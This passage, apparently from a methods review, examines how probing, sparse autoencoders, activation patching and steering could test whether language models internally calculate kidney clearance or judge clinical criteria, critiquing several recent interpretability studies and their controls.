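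Both scores could be close to perfect if the model keeps accurate copies of the inputs, even if it has also calculated the clearance. The experimenter could then train both probes on only 50 or 100 patients. If the clearance has a strong direction of its own, a probe should need fewer examples to find it than to learn how to combine the inputs.

For the 2021 CKD-EPI formula, the experimenter could build a second sham in which the slope changes at a creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dL for everybody. They could then test whether the probe reads the true version better than the sham.

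Another control fits the same regression to the inputs instead of the hidden states. With all four facts on a logarithmic scale, it predicts the clearance perfectly and no probe can beat it, so the control is more useful with one or two facts left out. If a probe predicts no better than a regression on creatinine and weight alone, its accuracy is no evidence that age plays any part.

The experimenter can also shuffle the clearances among the patients and fit the probe again, a control that Vaidyanathan and colleagues credit to Hewitt and Liang (2019). The probe should then fail on the test group. If it does not, the test group has probably leaked into the training data. Shuffling cannot detect a probe that computes the clearance from copied inputs, because that probe will also fail on shuffled values.

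Finally, the experimenter can train the probe on one wording or set of units and test it on another without refitting. A probe that relies on the numeral in "1.1 mg/dL" will misread "97 micromol/L". The probe would pass if the model converts both to the same scale, but the model might have converted the inputs without computing the clinical quantity, so the sham probe needs the same test.

The table gives the expected results for three kinds of hidden state. The last column assumes that the clearance has replaced the inputs.

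| Probe, scored on new patients | Copied inputs | Inputs on a common scale | Finished clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance, same wording | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Clearance, shuffled values | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Sham, same wording | As accurate as clearance | As accurate as clearance | Less accurate |
| Clearance, new units | Inaccurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Sham, new units | Inaccurate | As accurate as clearance | Less accurate |

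Sham formulas can also help where verdicts cannot. For example, a model might work out the highest acceptable creatinine for each patient instead of the clearance. In that case, (140 − age) × weight should be easier to read from its hidden states than a sham such as (140 − age) ÷ weight, but the full clearance should be no easier to read than the sham that multiplies by creatinine instead of dividing by it.

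### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not require the experimenter to decide in advance what to look for. It is a small network whose encoder turns each hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and whose decoder rebuilds the hidden state from them. It is trained, without clinical labels, to rebuild the hidden state accurately while keeping almost all features at zero for any given token. The autoencoder that Vaidyanathan and colleagues used for Qwen3-8B has 65,536 features, of which 100 are nonzero for any given token.

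The experimenter then uses some of the patients to find features whose activity follows a label or a quantity, and scores those features on the rest. Testing on held-out patients is essential because almost any label will match some of the 65,536 features by chance.

A single autoencoder feature that rose and fell with creatinine clearance, in patients of varied age and weight, would be better evidence than a probe, because the autoencoder's training does not specify which inputs to combine. The feature might still follow creatinine alone, so the partial baselines and the sham formula would still be needed. A continuous quantity might also be spread over several features, each active in part of the range.

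The method has known weaknesses, several of which Vaidyanathan and colleagues list in their review of earlier work. Autoencoders leave part of the hidden state unexplained, merge narrow concepts into broad ones, and learn different features when retrained on the same data. In some comparisons, ordinary probes have also detected concepts more accurately than autoencoders. Failing to find a clearance feature would therefore be weak evidence that the model doesn't represent clearance.

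### Diagnosis chapters in eleven models

Vaidyanathan and colleagues searched 11 open models, five from the Qwen family and six from Gemma, for features that indicate a patient's diagnosis. The models had 4 to 30 billion parameters. The team used 8,617 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. A medical coder had assigned each hospital stay a main diagnosis code, and the team grouped these codes into the 17 chapters of the ICD-9 classification, such as diseases of the circulatory or respiratory system. They chose the features using half of the summaries and scored them on the other half.

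The best single features reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. A probe on the whole hidden state reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the 11 models, so a single feature often contained most of the information a linear method could extract. The result also held in Qwen3-8B when the team kept all of a patient's notes in the same half of the data (AUC 0.877).

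To find out what the features respond to, the team counted how many of the ten best for each chapter were active on other kinds of text. The table shows the range of averages across the Qwen models.

| Text | Active features, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Full discharge notes from the chapter | 10 |
| A bare diagnosis, such as "acute myocardial infarction" | 2.0 to 2.7 |
| The title of the chapter | 1.3 to 2.9 |
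| Notes from a neighbouring chapter | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Sentences on geography, sports and food | 0 to 0.016 |

The team concludes that the features respond to the clinical situation in a note and not to its vocabulary. They may respond to the clinical situation, but the test does not rule out a response to vocabulary. All ten features are active on full notes because the team selected them on such notes. A discharge note also contains far more words than a diagnosis. A feature that responds to "stent" or "troponin" would be active on many heart patients' notes and inactive on the words "acute myocardial infarction". The low counts for neighbouring chapters show that length isn't the whole explanation, but those notes also use different words.

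Two other details suggest that the features reflect vocabulary. The features separated the chapters almost as well in the earliest layers as in later ones, and early hidden states still largely reflect individual words. In a classification task with the same notes, the team did not remove the section that lists the discharge diagnosis. The paper's main baselines are other ways of reading the hidden states. Comparing against a classifier that uses only how often each word appears in a note would show how much the hidden states add.

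The strongest evidence against a pure wording match comes from a change of style. The team applied the same directions, without refitting, to questions written by patients, and measured how much of the separation survived:

retention = (AUC on patient questions − 0.5) ÷ (AUC on discharge notes − 0.5)

The Qwen models kept 45% to 86% of their above-chance AUC. The AUC fell from 0.868 to 0.815 in Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.792 to 0.630 in Qwen3-8B. Patients and doctors use many of the same words, so vocabulary could still explain some of this, but the larger model's directions don't depend on the style of a discharge note.

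Information can be readable from a model's hidden states even when its answers don't reflect it. II-Medical-8B, a medical version of Qwen3-8B, gave the same answer letter for about 98% of the notes and chose the right chapter only 6.2% of the time, which is about chance. Yet its hidden states separated the true chapter from the others very clearly. Pushing hidden states along the chapter directions raised the probability of the right answer in this model, and by similar or smaller amounts in the others.

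A diagnosis chapter is a broad category that a coder assigns after reading the record, without doing any arithmetic. A feature for kidney and urinary diseases could have an AUC of 0.9 and still fail to distinguish a clearance of 48 from one of 52. If patient A were admitted to hospital with pneumonia, her note would belong to the respiratory chapter whatever her clearance. The study supports the claim that models represent what a note is about, but not the much stronger claim that they represent a calculated quantity.

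### Signals that come from the words

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, collected short medical claims with four grades of supporting evidence, from high to very low. He fitted a linear probe to the hidden state at the last token of each claim in 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and tested it on 3,093 new claims. The study also included a word-count baseline.

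| Test | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.718 |
| Same probe, shuffled grades | 0.448 |
| Word-count classifier, no language model | 0.789 |
| Probe trained on two grading systems, tested on a third | 0.520 |

The probe for evidence strength easily passed the shuffled-label test but did worse than a program that only counted words and word fragments. Adding the hidden states to the word counts made the result worse in every model. The probe also failed to transfer to a new grading system. If Tayebi Arasteh had run only the shuffled-label test, the study would have looked like good evidence that models represent evidence strength.

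Wording predicted the grades unusually well in this dataset because the grades were closely tied to each claim's source and phrasing. A model might do better on claims where these ties are weaker. But hospital records have similar ties, since notes on patients with poor kidney function tend to mention dialysis, kidney specialists and adjusted doses.

Evidence grades were most readable in the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters (AUC 0.757), and the signal tended to weaken in larger models. A model that really calculates clearance would presumably do it better at larger sizes, so a kidney probe could also test several sizes from one family with little extra work.

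Kumar, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Med-gte-hybrid*, predicted kidney function using their model, which turns clinical text into a single vector but doesn't generate text. They ran it on the notes from 10,000 hospital admissions of people with chronic kidney disease, then trained a small neural network to predict each patient's eGFR from the vectors. According to the paper, the notes did not state the eGFR. The predictions were off by 10.5 units on average, compared with 18.4 for always guessing the average eGFR.

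The vectors therefore contain information about kidney function, but that information need not come from a formula. The paper doesn't specify whether the notes still contained creatinine values. Even if they didn't, a note that mentions dialysis implies a very low eGFR, and 2,120 of the admissions had a code for end-stage kidney disease. The team suggests that the information came from demographics, symptoms and medication, which would be cue combination. An average error of 10.5 is also too large to judge patients near a threshold of 50. The neural network could also have combined the cues itself, which makes the result even harder to credit to the text model.

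Some inputs are hard to read from hidden states even when the record states them. In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) gave five open models prompts about people aged 1 to 100. In Llama 3.3-70B, the hidden states for successive ages formed a curve at many layers, with a break between 17 and 18 at some of them, which might reflect the distinction between children and adults. They measured the shape after reducing the hidden states to two dimensions with UMAP, which can bend or tear a smooth line, so the break may be smaller than it looks.

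Most of the models had at least one layer where age followed a nearly straight line. A poor score for a kidney probe at one layer may therefore only show that age does not follow a straight line there. For the same reason, the invented patients should all be adults, like the patients in most trials with a kidney criterion.

### The unstated step in a two-step question

Research on two-step questions offers better evidence that models can form a value that isn't in the prompt. To name the capital of the country where Oshawa is located, a model can first identify Canada and then recall Ottawa. Canada, which researchers call the bridge entity, does not appear in the question.

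Patchscopes is a common way to look for the bridge. The experimenter takes a hidden state from the question and inserts it into a different prompt that leads the model to describe whatever is at that position. If the model starts to describe Canada, the hidden state represented Canada. The method doesn't require training a probe, so the experimenter cannot accidentally build the answer into a probe's weights.

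*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this research. In one study it describes, Biran and colleagues found that early layers identified the bridge entity and later layers used it to find the answer. Many errors occurred because the model identified the bridge too late for the remaining layers to use it. Llama 2 models often recalled the bridge correctly but failed to apply it.

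A model can also skip the bridge, here the country, and link a city directly to its country's capital if the two often appear together in the training data. Pan and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues found the bridge in hidden states when models reasoned in two steps, but not when the question allowed such a shortcut. Without the shortcuts, performance dropped by a factor of nearly three. For a kidney criterion, the equivalent shortcut is matching the wording. Using records that contain only the numbers would rule it out.

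The survey describes a similar shortcut in arithmetic. Lin and colleagues found that models often treated a calculation as an unordered set of operations, as if the order of numbers in a subtraction didn't matter. The shortcut worked on problems with a fixed layout but failed when the facts came in random order. A test of whether models compute kidney function should therefore vary the order of age, weight and creatinine in the record.

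*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) provides evidence that a model uses the bridge, which in this experiment is a country. Gemma-2-27B saw pairs of a city and its country's capital, such as "Sydney, Canberra" and "Nantes, Paris", and had to complete a new pair. Other prompts paired places with telephone codes. The experimenters copied the output of two attention heads from a telephone-code prompt about one country into a capital-city prompt about another. The model then often produced the first country's capital, not the telephone code that would be expected if the heads carried the finished answer. In one version of the experiment, that capital became the model's top answer more than 40% of the time and was among its top ten at least 73% of the time. The heads therefore carried something close to the country itself, in a form the model could use to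 answer different questions.

### Answers that appear before the middle step

The order in which values become readable may not be the order in which the model calculates them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using Patchscopes on GPT-J-6B and Llama 3-8B. They looked at questions with two to four steps for which the model got every single step and the final answer right.

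On two-step questions, the bridge became readable in earlier layers than the answer. In Llama 3, the average layer was 4.6 for the bridge, read at the end of the question's subject, and 10.1 for the answer, read at the end of the question. On four-step questions the order reversed, with the first bridge readable at layer 5.6 and the final answer at layer 4.2. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model recalls likely answers directly from the context in its early layers and selects among them in later layers.

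Both models are old and fairly small, and Patchscopes gives noisy results in early layers, although the reversal remained after the team filtered out doubtful readings. An eligibility verdict based on a clearance has two steps, like the questions that showed no reversal, but the first step is itself a calculation with several parts, and a verdict is much easier to guess than a capital. For a woman of 74 with raised creatinine, "not included" might be readable before the model has calculated her clearance. The layer where a verdict first appears would not prove whether the model did the calculation or whether the verdict depends on it.

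### How far a country resembles a clearance

Canada and a clearance of 37 are both intermediate values that a model may need to answer a question, but they call for different evidence. The word "Oshawa" doesn't contain the country, so if a probe or other method that wasn't trained on Oshawa can read Canada from the hidden state, the information must come from the model's knowledge. The record already contains everything needed to calculate a clearance, so a method that reads one from the hidden state may be calculating it from accurate copies of the record's values. A clearance probe therefore needs a sham formula as a control, while a probe for a bridge entity such as Canada does not.

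The model also obtains the two values differently. It can recall that Oshawa is in Canada because many texts contain that fact, but it has to calculate an invented patient's clearance, which no text contains, by subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Pan and colleagues report that the number of steps a model can take in its hidden states depends on how many layers it has. Success with countries therefore doesn't show that the same model could calculate a clearance without writing anything down.

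Patchscopes can reveal a country as text because the country has a name. A clearance of 36.8 has no standard wording, so the model might output "37", "stage 3 kidney disease" or "poor kidney function" for the same hidden state. Only the number would be precise enough to compare with a threshold of 50. A vaguer description would be as consistent with the model combining cues as with it calculating the clearance exactly.

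Some evidence suggests that hidden states can carry a continuous intermediate value. *Latent Concept Disentanglement* also trained two-layer models from scratch to add an unstated number to each input after seeing a few examples. The hidden states for different numbers lay almost on a line, and moving a hidden state along that line changed the number the model added by roughly the expected amount. These tiny models had learned nothing else, and they had to infer one number from examples, not calculate it from four clinical facts.

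The test of reuse also applies to clinical quantities. Gemma used the same representation of a country to recall its capital and its telephone code. Similarly, if a model represents creatinine clearance, a direction fitted on records with the criterion "at least 50 mL/min" should also give the right value when the criterion is "at least 30 mL/min" or when the question is about a drug dose. A direction that works only with the original criterion is more likely to represent whether the patient meets that criterion.

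## Changing the internal quantity and watching the verdict

Testing whether a verdict depends on the creatinine clearance in a model's hidden states requires changing that value and checking whether the verdict changes to match. No published study seems to have done this with an eligibility criterion. The closest experiments used triage messages, hospital diagnoses, everyday puzzles and a toy rule about numbers. All used open models (4 to 30 billion parameters) because outsiders cannot edit the hidden states of commercial ones.

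### Patching, interchange and steering

In activation patching, the experimenter copies one token's hidden state from a donor run, such as one on patient B's record, into the same layer of a base run, such as one on patient A's. The remaining layers then run with the copied state in place.

To measure the effect, researchers compare the model's scores for the two possible answers. These scores are called logits, and the model converts them into probabilities. If LD is the logit of "included" minus the logit of "not included", the recovered effect is:

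R = (LD patched − LD base) ÷ (LD donor − LD base)

An R of 0 means the patch did not change LD, and an R of 1 means the patched run prefers the donor's answer as strongly as the donor run did. Suppose LD is −4 for patient A and +6 for patient B, the donor, and the patch moves patient A's LD to +3.5. R is then 7.5 ÷ 10, or 0.75. Patient A's verdict flips when LD crosses zero, at an R of 0.4, so studies often also report how many answers flip.

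A high R is easy to get because the last token's hidden state in the top layer determines the answer, so copying that state gives an R of 1 however the model reached its verdict. Patient B's state may contain his age, weight and creatinine as well as any clearance the model computed, and patching the whole state transfers all of these at once.

Learned-subspace interchange, or distributed alignment search, is the method that Sasaki and colleagues used on lengths. It replaces only part of the state:

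new state = base state + QQᵀ(donor state − base state)

Q is a set of k perpendicular directions, often between one and eight, in a space with thousands of dimensions. The edit moves the base state to the donor's position along those directions and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts Q until the edited runs give the answers that a hypothesis predicts. The experimenter then scores it on new pairs of prompts:

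interchange accuracy = swaps that give the predicted answer ÷ all swaps tested

Steering doesn't need a donor run. The experimenter adds a fixed vector v to the hidden state, multiplied by a strength α:

new state = state + α × v

The vector is often the difference between the average states of two groups of prompts. A large α can push a state far outside its usual range and change answers just by disrupting the model, so the experimenter also needs to try random vectors of the same length.

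### A rule about dogs and cats

A clearance criterion is a conditional rule that gives the answer "included" if the clearance is at least 50 and "not included" otherwise. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) studied a much simpler rule, "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". Each prompt contained the rule, eight worked examples and a new number.

The experiment tests whether the hidden state at the end of the prompt carries the truth of the condition or the answer word. The two always go together in ordinary prompts, so a second rule swaps the animals used as answer words. This gives one base prompt and three donor prompts. In the example below, the base prompt has the standard rule and the number 7, so its answer is "dog".

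| Donor prompt | Condition in the donor | Donor's answer | Base answer if the state carries the condition | Base answer if the state carries the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, number 2 | False | Cat | Switches to cat | Switches to cat |
| Swapped rule, number 7 | True | Cat | Stays dog | Switches to cat |
| Swapped rule, number 2 | False | Dog | Switches to cat | Stays dog |

In Gemma-3-4B, with English prompts, patches at layers 20 to 22 followed the condition. The swapped rule never flipped the answer when its condition was true, but flipped it 97% to 100% of the time when the condition was false. At layer 23 the pattern reversed, with flip rates of 99% for true conditions and 0% for false ones. Patches at the number's own token had the most effect at layers 14 and 15 and none by layer 20. The model therefore seems to evaluate the condition where it reads the number, move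 the result to the end of the prompt, and then turn it into a word.

The full experiment used 250 items, three models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B) and six languages (English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala). Numerals and answer words were the same in every language. Thavarasa and Sukumar analysed only items for which the model answered all four prompts correctly. They set the pass mark in advance: at the layer where the standard-rule donor flipped the most answers, the swapped rule had to flip at least 60% of answers with a false condition and at most 20% with a true one.

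Of the 18 combinations of model and language, 17 passed. Qwen3-8B in Tamil failed, reaching 57% when the threshold was 60%. It passed at an earlier layer, but the team checked that layer only after seeing the result. The pattern also held in Gemma-3-4B with three possible answers, and with "block" and "allow" in place of the animals.

The evidence that other conditions work the same way is weaker. For "greater than 3", "greater than 7", set membership and "is a vowel", the team used only the standard-rule donor, which changes the condition and the answer word together. The layers selected for "greater than 3" and "greater than 7" were 27 and 29, which carried the answer word in the "greater than 5" case.

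The main result also leaves open whether the state carries the truth of the condition or only a copy of the number, since either would explain the flips. Patching between rules with different limits would distinguish the two, but Thavarasa and Sukumar note that they did not run that test. They do have indirect evidence for a truth value. Replacing the state along a single learned direction for truth recovered 0.67 of the effect, compared with 0.03 for a random direction.

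If the state does carry a truth value, its counterpart in trial screening is "meets the criterion", not a clearance value. The prompts stated the number, so the models did not have to calculate it before comparing it with 5.

### A perfect score that did not transfer

Thavarasa and Sukumar also looked for a separate step that turns the truth of the condition into the right answer word. At the layer where the answer word first appeared, they trained subspaces with one, two, four or eight directions on 48 dog and cat items and tested them on 32 more. Interchange accuracy was 1.00 for every subspace size in all three models.

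When applied to a rule whose answers were "fox" and "owl", the same subspaces flipped at most 1.3% of answers in Gemma-3-4B and none in the other two models. Yet in Gemma-3-4B, the subspace trained on English prompts flipped 97% to 100% of answers in Tamil and Chinese, where the answers were still "dog" and "cat". The subspace was therefore tied to those two words rather than to a general way of choosing an answer.

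Training on "dog" and "cat" together with "block" and "allow" did not help. The new subspace scored 1.00 on both training pairs but at most 0.009 on "fox" and "owl". It scored up to 0.46 on "flag" and "approve", probably because these words resemble "block" and "allow".

Without the transfer control, the perfect score would have looked like proof of a routing mechanism. Training searches thousands of dimensions for anything that produces the predicted answers, and testing on new items does not expose a spurious solution if those items use the same answer words. Thavarasa and Sukumar cite earlier work in which learned subspaces passed interchange tests without reflecting a real mechanism, even in models with random weights.

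The same could happen with eligibility. A subspace that switches verdicts between "included" and "not included" might encode the clearance, the verdict or only the difference between those two labels. Repeating the test with "yes" and "no" would show whether the subspace is tied to the labels. Failure to transfer is weaker evidence, because the experiment looked at small linear subspaces at one place in each model and could have missed a routing step spread over several layers.

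### Swapping clearances between patients

The following proposed, unpublished design adapts these tests to the kidney criterion "creatinine clearance of at least 50 mL/min by Cockcroft-Gault, using actual body weight". The model may output only a label.

1. Check that the model gives the right verdicts for varied patients and at several limits. If it does not, there may be no hidden calculation to find.
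2. Train a small subspace on pairs of patients, at the last token before the verdict. The target is the verdict that the donor's clearance would give under the limit in the base prompt.
3. Test the subspace on new pairs for which the clearance, the creatinine and the donor's verdict predict different results.

The patch needs to be limited to a small subspace because patching the whole state would also copy the donor's age, weight and creatinine. Later layers could then calculate the donor's clearance from those values and produce the expected verdict, even if the patched layer did not represent clearance.

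The base patient in the table is a 40-year-old woman who weighs 90 kg and has a creatinine of 2.36 mg/dL. Her clearance is 45, so she fails the eligibility criterion.

| Donor | Donor's own result | If the swap carries clearance | If it carries creatinine | If it carries the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 80 years, 60 kg, creatinine 0.94 | 45 against 50, fails | Still fails | Switches to meets | Still fails |
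| Woman, 30 years, 100 kg, creatinine 2.3 | 56 against 50, meets | Switches to meets | Still fails | Switches to meets |
| The same woman, with a limit of 60 in her prompt | 56 against 60, fails | Switches to meets | Still fails | Still fails |

The first donor has the same clearance as the base patient but a very different age, weight and creatinine, so the verdict should stay the same. If the swap transferred only the donor's creatinine, the base patient's clearance would become 113 and she would pass. An unchanged verdict could also mean that the swap did nothing, so this row is informative only if the other swaps have their expected effects.

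The second donor's clearance of 56 is on the other side of the limit, so it should flip the verdict. Changing the limit in her prompt to 60 then separates the clearance from the verdict, because 56 fails against 60 but passes against the base prompt's 50. A state that carries the distance from the limit would give the same results as one that carries the verdict. If the test gave those results, the experimenter could repeat it at earlier layers, before the model has compared the clearance with the limit.

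To test for reuse, the experimenter could apply the same subspace, without retraining, to a dosing question about an invented drug: "full dose if creatinine clearance is at least 50 mL/min, half dose if it is lower". Replacing the base patient's clearance of 45 with 56 should change the answer from "half" to "full". The model can't recall real dosing advice for an invented drug, and the new answer words test whether the effect transfers beyond the original answers. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might calculate clearance at a different layer for a different prompt.

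As a control, the experimenter would train a second subspace to produce the verdicts predicted by the sham formula from the probing experiments, which multiplies by creatinine instead of dividing by it. If the second subspace did as well on new patients as the clearance subspace, the training could impose almost any formula, and the clearance result would be little evidence that the model computes clearance.

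### Triage errors and the "knowledge-action gap"

If a model's hidden states contain the right answer but its output is wrong, an intervention might correct it. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretability without actionability*, using 400 triage cases, 144 of which contained a hazard that called for action. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct detected 65 of the hazards, a sensitivity of 45%, but a linear probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. The team calls this difference a "knowledge-action gap" and tried several ways to close it.

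| Intervention | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard concepts | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Switching off random concepts | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raising hazard features in a sparse autoencoder | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding a difference vector at layer 22, strength 5 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
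| Adding a difference vector at layer 23, strength 10 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Steerling-8B passes its computation through 33,732 named concepts that an experimenter can set by hand. Changing the hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones. The difference vectors are the average state for detected hazards minus the average state for missed ones. The paper calls the layer 22 version activation patching, although it adds a vector rather than copying a state from another run.

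The best intervention corrected 24% of the misses, but Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before they could test a random vector at the same strength. At strength 5, a random vector corrected three misses and lost nine correct detections, while the chosen vector had a net gain of ten, so the chosen vector's direction probably matters. However, they do not report how many of the 256 harmless cases became false alarms after steering, and a vector that made the model recommend a doctor for everybody would also have corrected misses.

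Oddly, the autoencoder edit changed no outputs, even with random features. The team suggests that later layers compensated for the edit, but it may also have been too weak or never have taken effect. To catch this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting how many answers change at all. In one of their experiments, a dose that was too small changed 13 of 1,624 answers, compared with 12 for a random vector.

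The probe's high score may reflect the style of the text as much as the hazards. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages about patients on Medicaid. A probe that only told the two sources apart would reach an AUC of about 0.83. The actual probe scored 0.964 at the first layer, and its lowest score at any layer was 0.954, at layer 3. A signal this strong at the first layer may come from individual words, especially as the team averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt.

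The remaining accuracy could come from recognising hazards or from hazard-related vocabulary. Testing the probe on the physician's cases alone would remove the difference in source, and a word-count classifier would show how much of the accuracy vocabulary can explain. The paper reports neither test. An eligibility study could have the same problem if its ineligible patients came from a kidney clinic and its eligible ones from other wards.

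The output score was also too low. The team's program looked for set phrases, so it counted "call your doctor" as a detection but not "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a broader list of phrases, sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%, and misses fell from 79 to 39. The steering tests used the original list, so some of the "corrections" may have been only changes in phrasing.

The paper's gap of 53 percentage points between AUC and sensitivity is also invalid, because AUC measures how well a score ranks cases, while sensitivity depends on where the model sets its cutoff for raising an alarm. The study is reasonable evidence that a readable signal may be of little use for correcting errors, but much weaker evidence that the model had recognised almost every hazard.

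### Steering towards a diagnosis

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether the directions they had found for diagnosis chapters affect a model's answers. They asked each model to pick the right chapter from a lettered list and added the correct chapter's direction to the last token's hidden state. They chose the layer and strength using half of the notes and measured the effect on the other half.

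The probability of the correct letter rose by 4.1 to 7.8 percentage points in the five Qwen models. In the six Gemma models it rose by only 0.1 to 1.9 points, and for two of them the confidence interval included zero. The team ran four controls:

- They shuffled the chapter labels and built the directions again, to check that the procedure could not produce a useful direction from meaningless groups.
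- They added the direction for a wrong chapter, in case any push towards medical content would help.
- They added random vectors of the same size.
- They added the vector that most directly raises the score of the correct letter.

The last control tests whether the chapter directions only favour an answer letter, which was the problem with the dog and cat subspace. In Qwen3-8B, the chapter directions were almost perpendicular to the vectors for the answer letters, and adding the letter vectors did not reproduce the gain. The chapter directions therefore seem to do more than favour a letter.

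The team subtracted the effect of random vectors from the effect of the chapter direction, which made the result larger in some models because random vectors did harm there. In the pretrained Gemma-3-27B, the chapter direction raised the correct letter's probability by 0.15 points, which could be chance, while random vectors lowered it by 3.2 points. The paper reports the difference as a chapter-specific effect of 3.3 points. This shows that the chapter direction disrupts the model less than a random one does, but it doesn't show that the model uses the direction to reach its answer.

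Steering worked best at a different layer from the one where the chapters were most readable. The chapters were about equally readable throughout Qwen3-8B, but raising the steering dose from weakest to strongest changed the correct letter's probability by 28.3 points at some layers and 2.2 at others. An experimenter who patches a clearance value only where a probe reads it best could miss the layer where it affects the verdict.

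The team also steered three models as the models wrote diagnoses in their own words. Steering toward the correct chapter gave 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred notes, although the gain in one model could be chance (p = 0.08). Steering in random directions did not help, and steering toward the wrong chapter made the diagnoses worse. The experimenter had to supply the correct chapter, which the team justifies by noting that a hospital system often knows which department it serves. The result is modest evidence of cause, because the notes still listed the discharge diagnosis and steering may have made the models more likely to copy it.

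Steering a kidney criterion would need a stricter test than these, because a vector for "kidney disease" could make "not included" more likely for every patient. One option, proposed here, is to measure the steering dose at which each patient's verdict flips. On a natural logarithmic scale, raising patient A's clearance from 37 to the limit of 50 is a shift of 0.30, while a patient with a clearance of 45 needs a shift of only 0.11. If a direction represents clearance, patient A should need almost three times the dose. Lowering the limit to 40 should reduce the shift she needs to about 0.08, and the dose in proportion.

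### Having a fact and using it

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested whether models act on what they represent, using everyday puzzles with a hidden constraint. One well-known puzzle asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Many models answer "walk", although the car has to be there to be washed.

The team wrote four versions of each of 100 scenarios. In the first, the constraint applied but was unstated, and in the second, it no longer applied. The third added a hint that stated the constraint outright. The fourth replaced the hint with a neutral sentence of similar length, to check that any gain came from the hint's content. The team then defined four conditions for saying that a model has a constraint and uses it, and tested two open models.

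| Condition | Pass mark | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: a probe can tell whether the constraint applies | Accuracy above 80% | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Symmetry: the probe is about as accurate with the constraint as without it | Gap of at most 5 points | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Routing: the probe's reading tracks the preference for the right answer | Correlation above 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
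| Repair: a patch from the explicit version helps when the constraint applies | More than 1 nat | +6.38 | −0.07 |
| Repair, continued: the same patch has little effect when it does not apply | At most 1 nat either way | −0.84 | +0.03 |

In Qwen3-14B, the patch raised the average preference for the right answer from 1.4 to 7.8 nats (units of log-probability), or from odds of about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1. This is fairly good evidence because the patch had only a small effect on the version without the constraint. A patch that simply carried the answer "drive" should have pushed that version strongly towards the wrong answer.

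Li and colleagues conclude that models have the constraint in these puzzles but fail because they do not route it into their decision. Some of the evidence for this is weak. The versions with and without the constraint are worded differently, so a probe could be detecting the wording rather than a representation of the constraint. The routing and repair results are also inconsistent, since Qwen3-14B has the lower correlation but by far the larger response to patching. A weak correlation along one probe's direction therefore doesn't show that the hidden state has no influence.

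The failed repair in GPT-OSS-20B involved patching one token at one layer. Before patching, the model preferred the right answer by only 0.49 nats, although it solved 77% of these puzzles when responding normally. The team may have measured this preference before the model reached an answer, because GPT-OSS normally writes out its reasoning first. The paper also mentions a control with shuffled donors but gives no results for it.

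The explicit version suggests a test for models that get kidney verdicts wrong, though this too is a proposal. Suppose a model sees patient A's age, weight and creatinine and wrongly accepts her for a trial that requires a minimum clearance of 50 mL/min. The patch comes from a donor prompt that states her clearance as 37 mL/min and sets the minimum at 30, so the donor's verdict is "meets". Patient A's verdict should change to "fails" if the patch carries the clearance, and stay at "meets" if it carries the donor's verdict.

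A successful repair would suggest that the model can compare a given clearance with a limit but fails to calculate the clearance itself. The paired control is patient A at 75 kg, whose clearance is 53. The donor record would state a clearance of 53 and a limit of 60, and her verdict should stay at "meets". If neither patch has an effect, the model may represent a stated clearance differently from a calculated one, so the experimenter should also try patching other layers and the token where the record states the number.

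## Performance status: a quantity without a formula

No formula can settle whether a patient meets an ECOG performance status criterion, as Cockcroft-Gault can for a kidney function criterion. A clinician judges the grade, and another clinician who sees the same patient may well choose a different one. When a note doesn't state the grade, any reader, including a model, has to judge it from the rest of the note.

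This also makes combining cues harder to distinguish from computing an exact quantity. Weighing cues is a shortcut for estimating kidney function, but it is how clinicians assign a performance status, so the question is which cues a model weighs. A model that infers the grade should respond to what the patient can do, however the note words it, and not to words that merely tend to accompany good or poor function.

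### How often clinicians agree

Sørensen, Klee and colleagues (1993), in *Performance status assessment in cancer patients. An inter-observer variability study*, had three oncologists separately interview 100 in-patients at a Copenhagen hospital. All three chose the same grade for 40 patients, two of the three agreed on 53, and all three differed on seven. Any two oncologists therefore agreed about 58% of the time. Given how often they used each grade, chance alone would produce about 24%. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

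kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The overall kappa was 0.44, and grade 2 had the lowest of any grade (0.31). Grade 2 matters most for eligibility because patients with that grade pass a limit of 0–2 but fail a limit of 0–1.

Agreement was much better on the division between grades 0–2 and 3–4. When one oncologist put a patient in grades 0–2, the probability that another did the same was 0.92; for grades 3–4, it was 0.82. These probabilities imply a kappa of about 0.7. The study does not report agreement for a limit of 0–1. The three oncologists placed 58, 55 and 57 patients in grades 0 and 1, but these were not necessarily the same patients.

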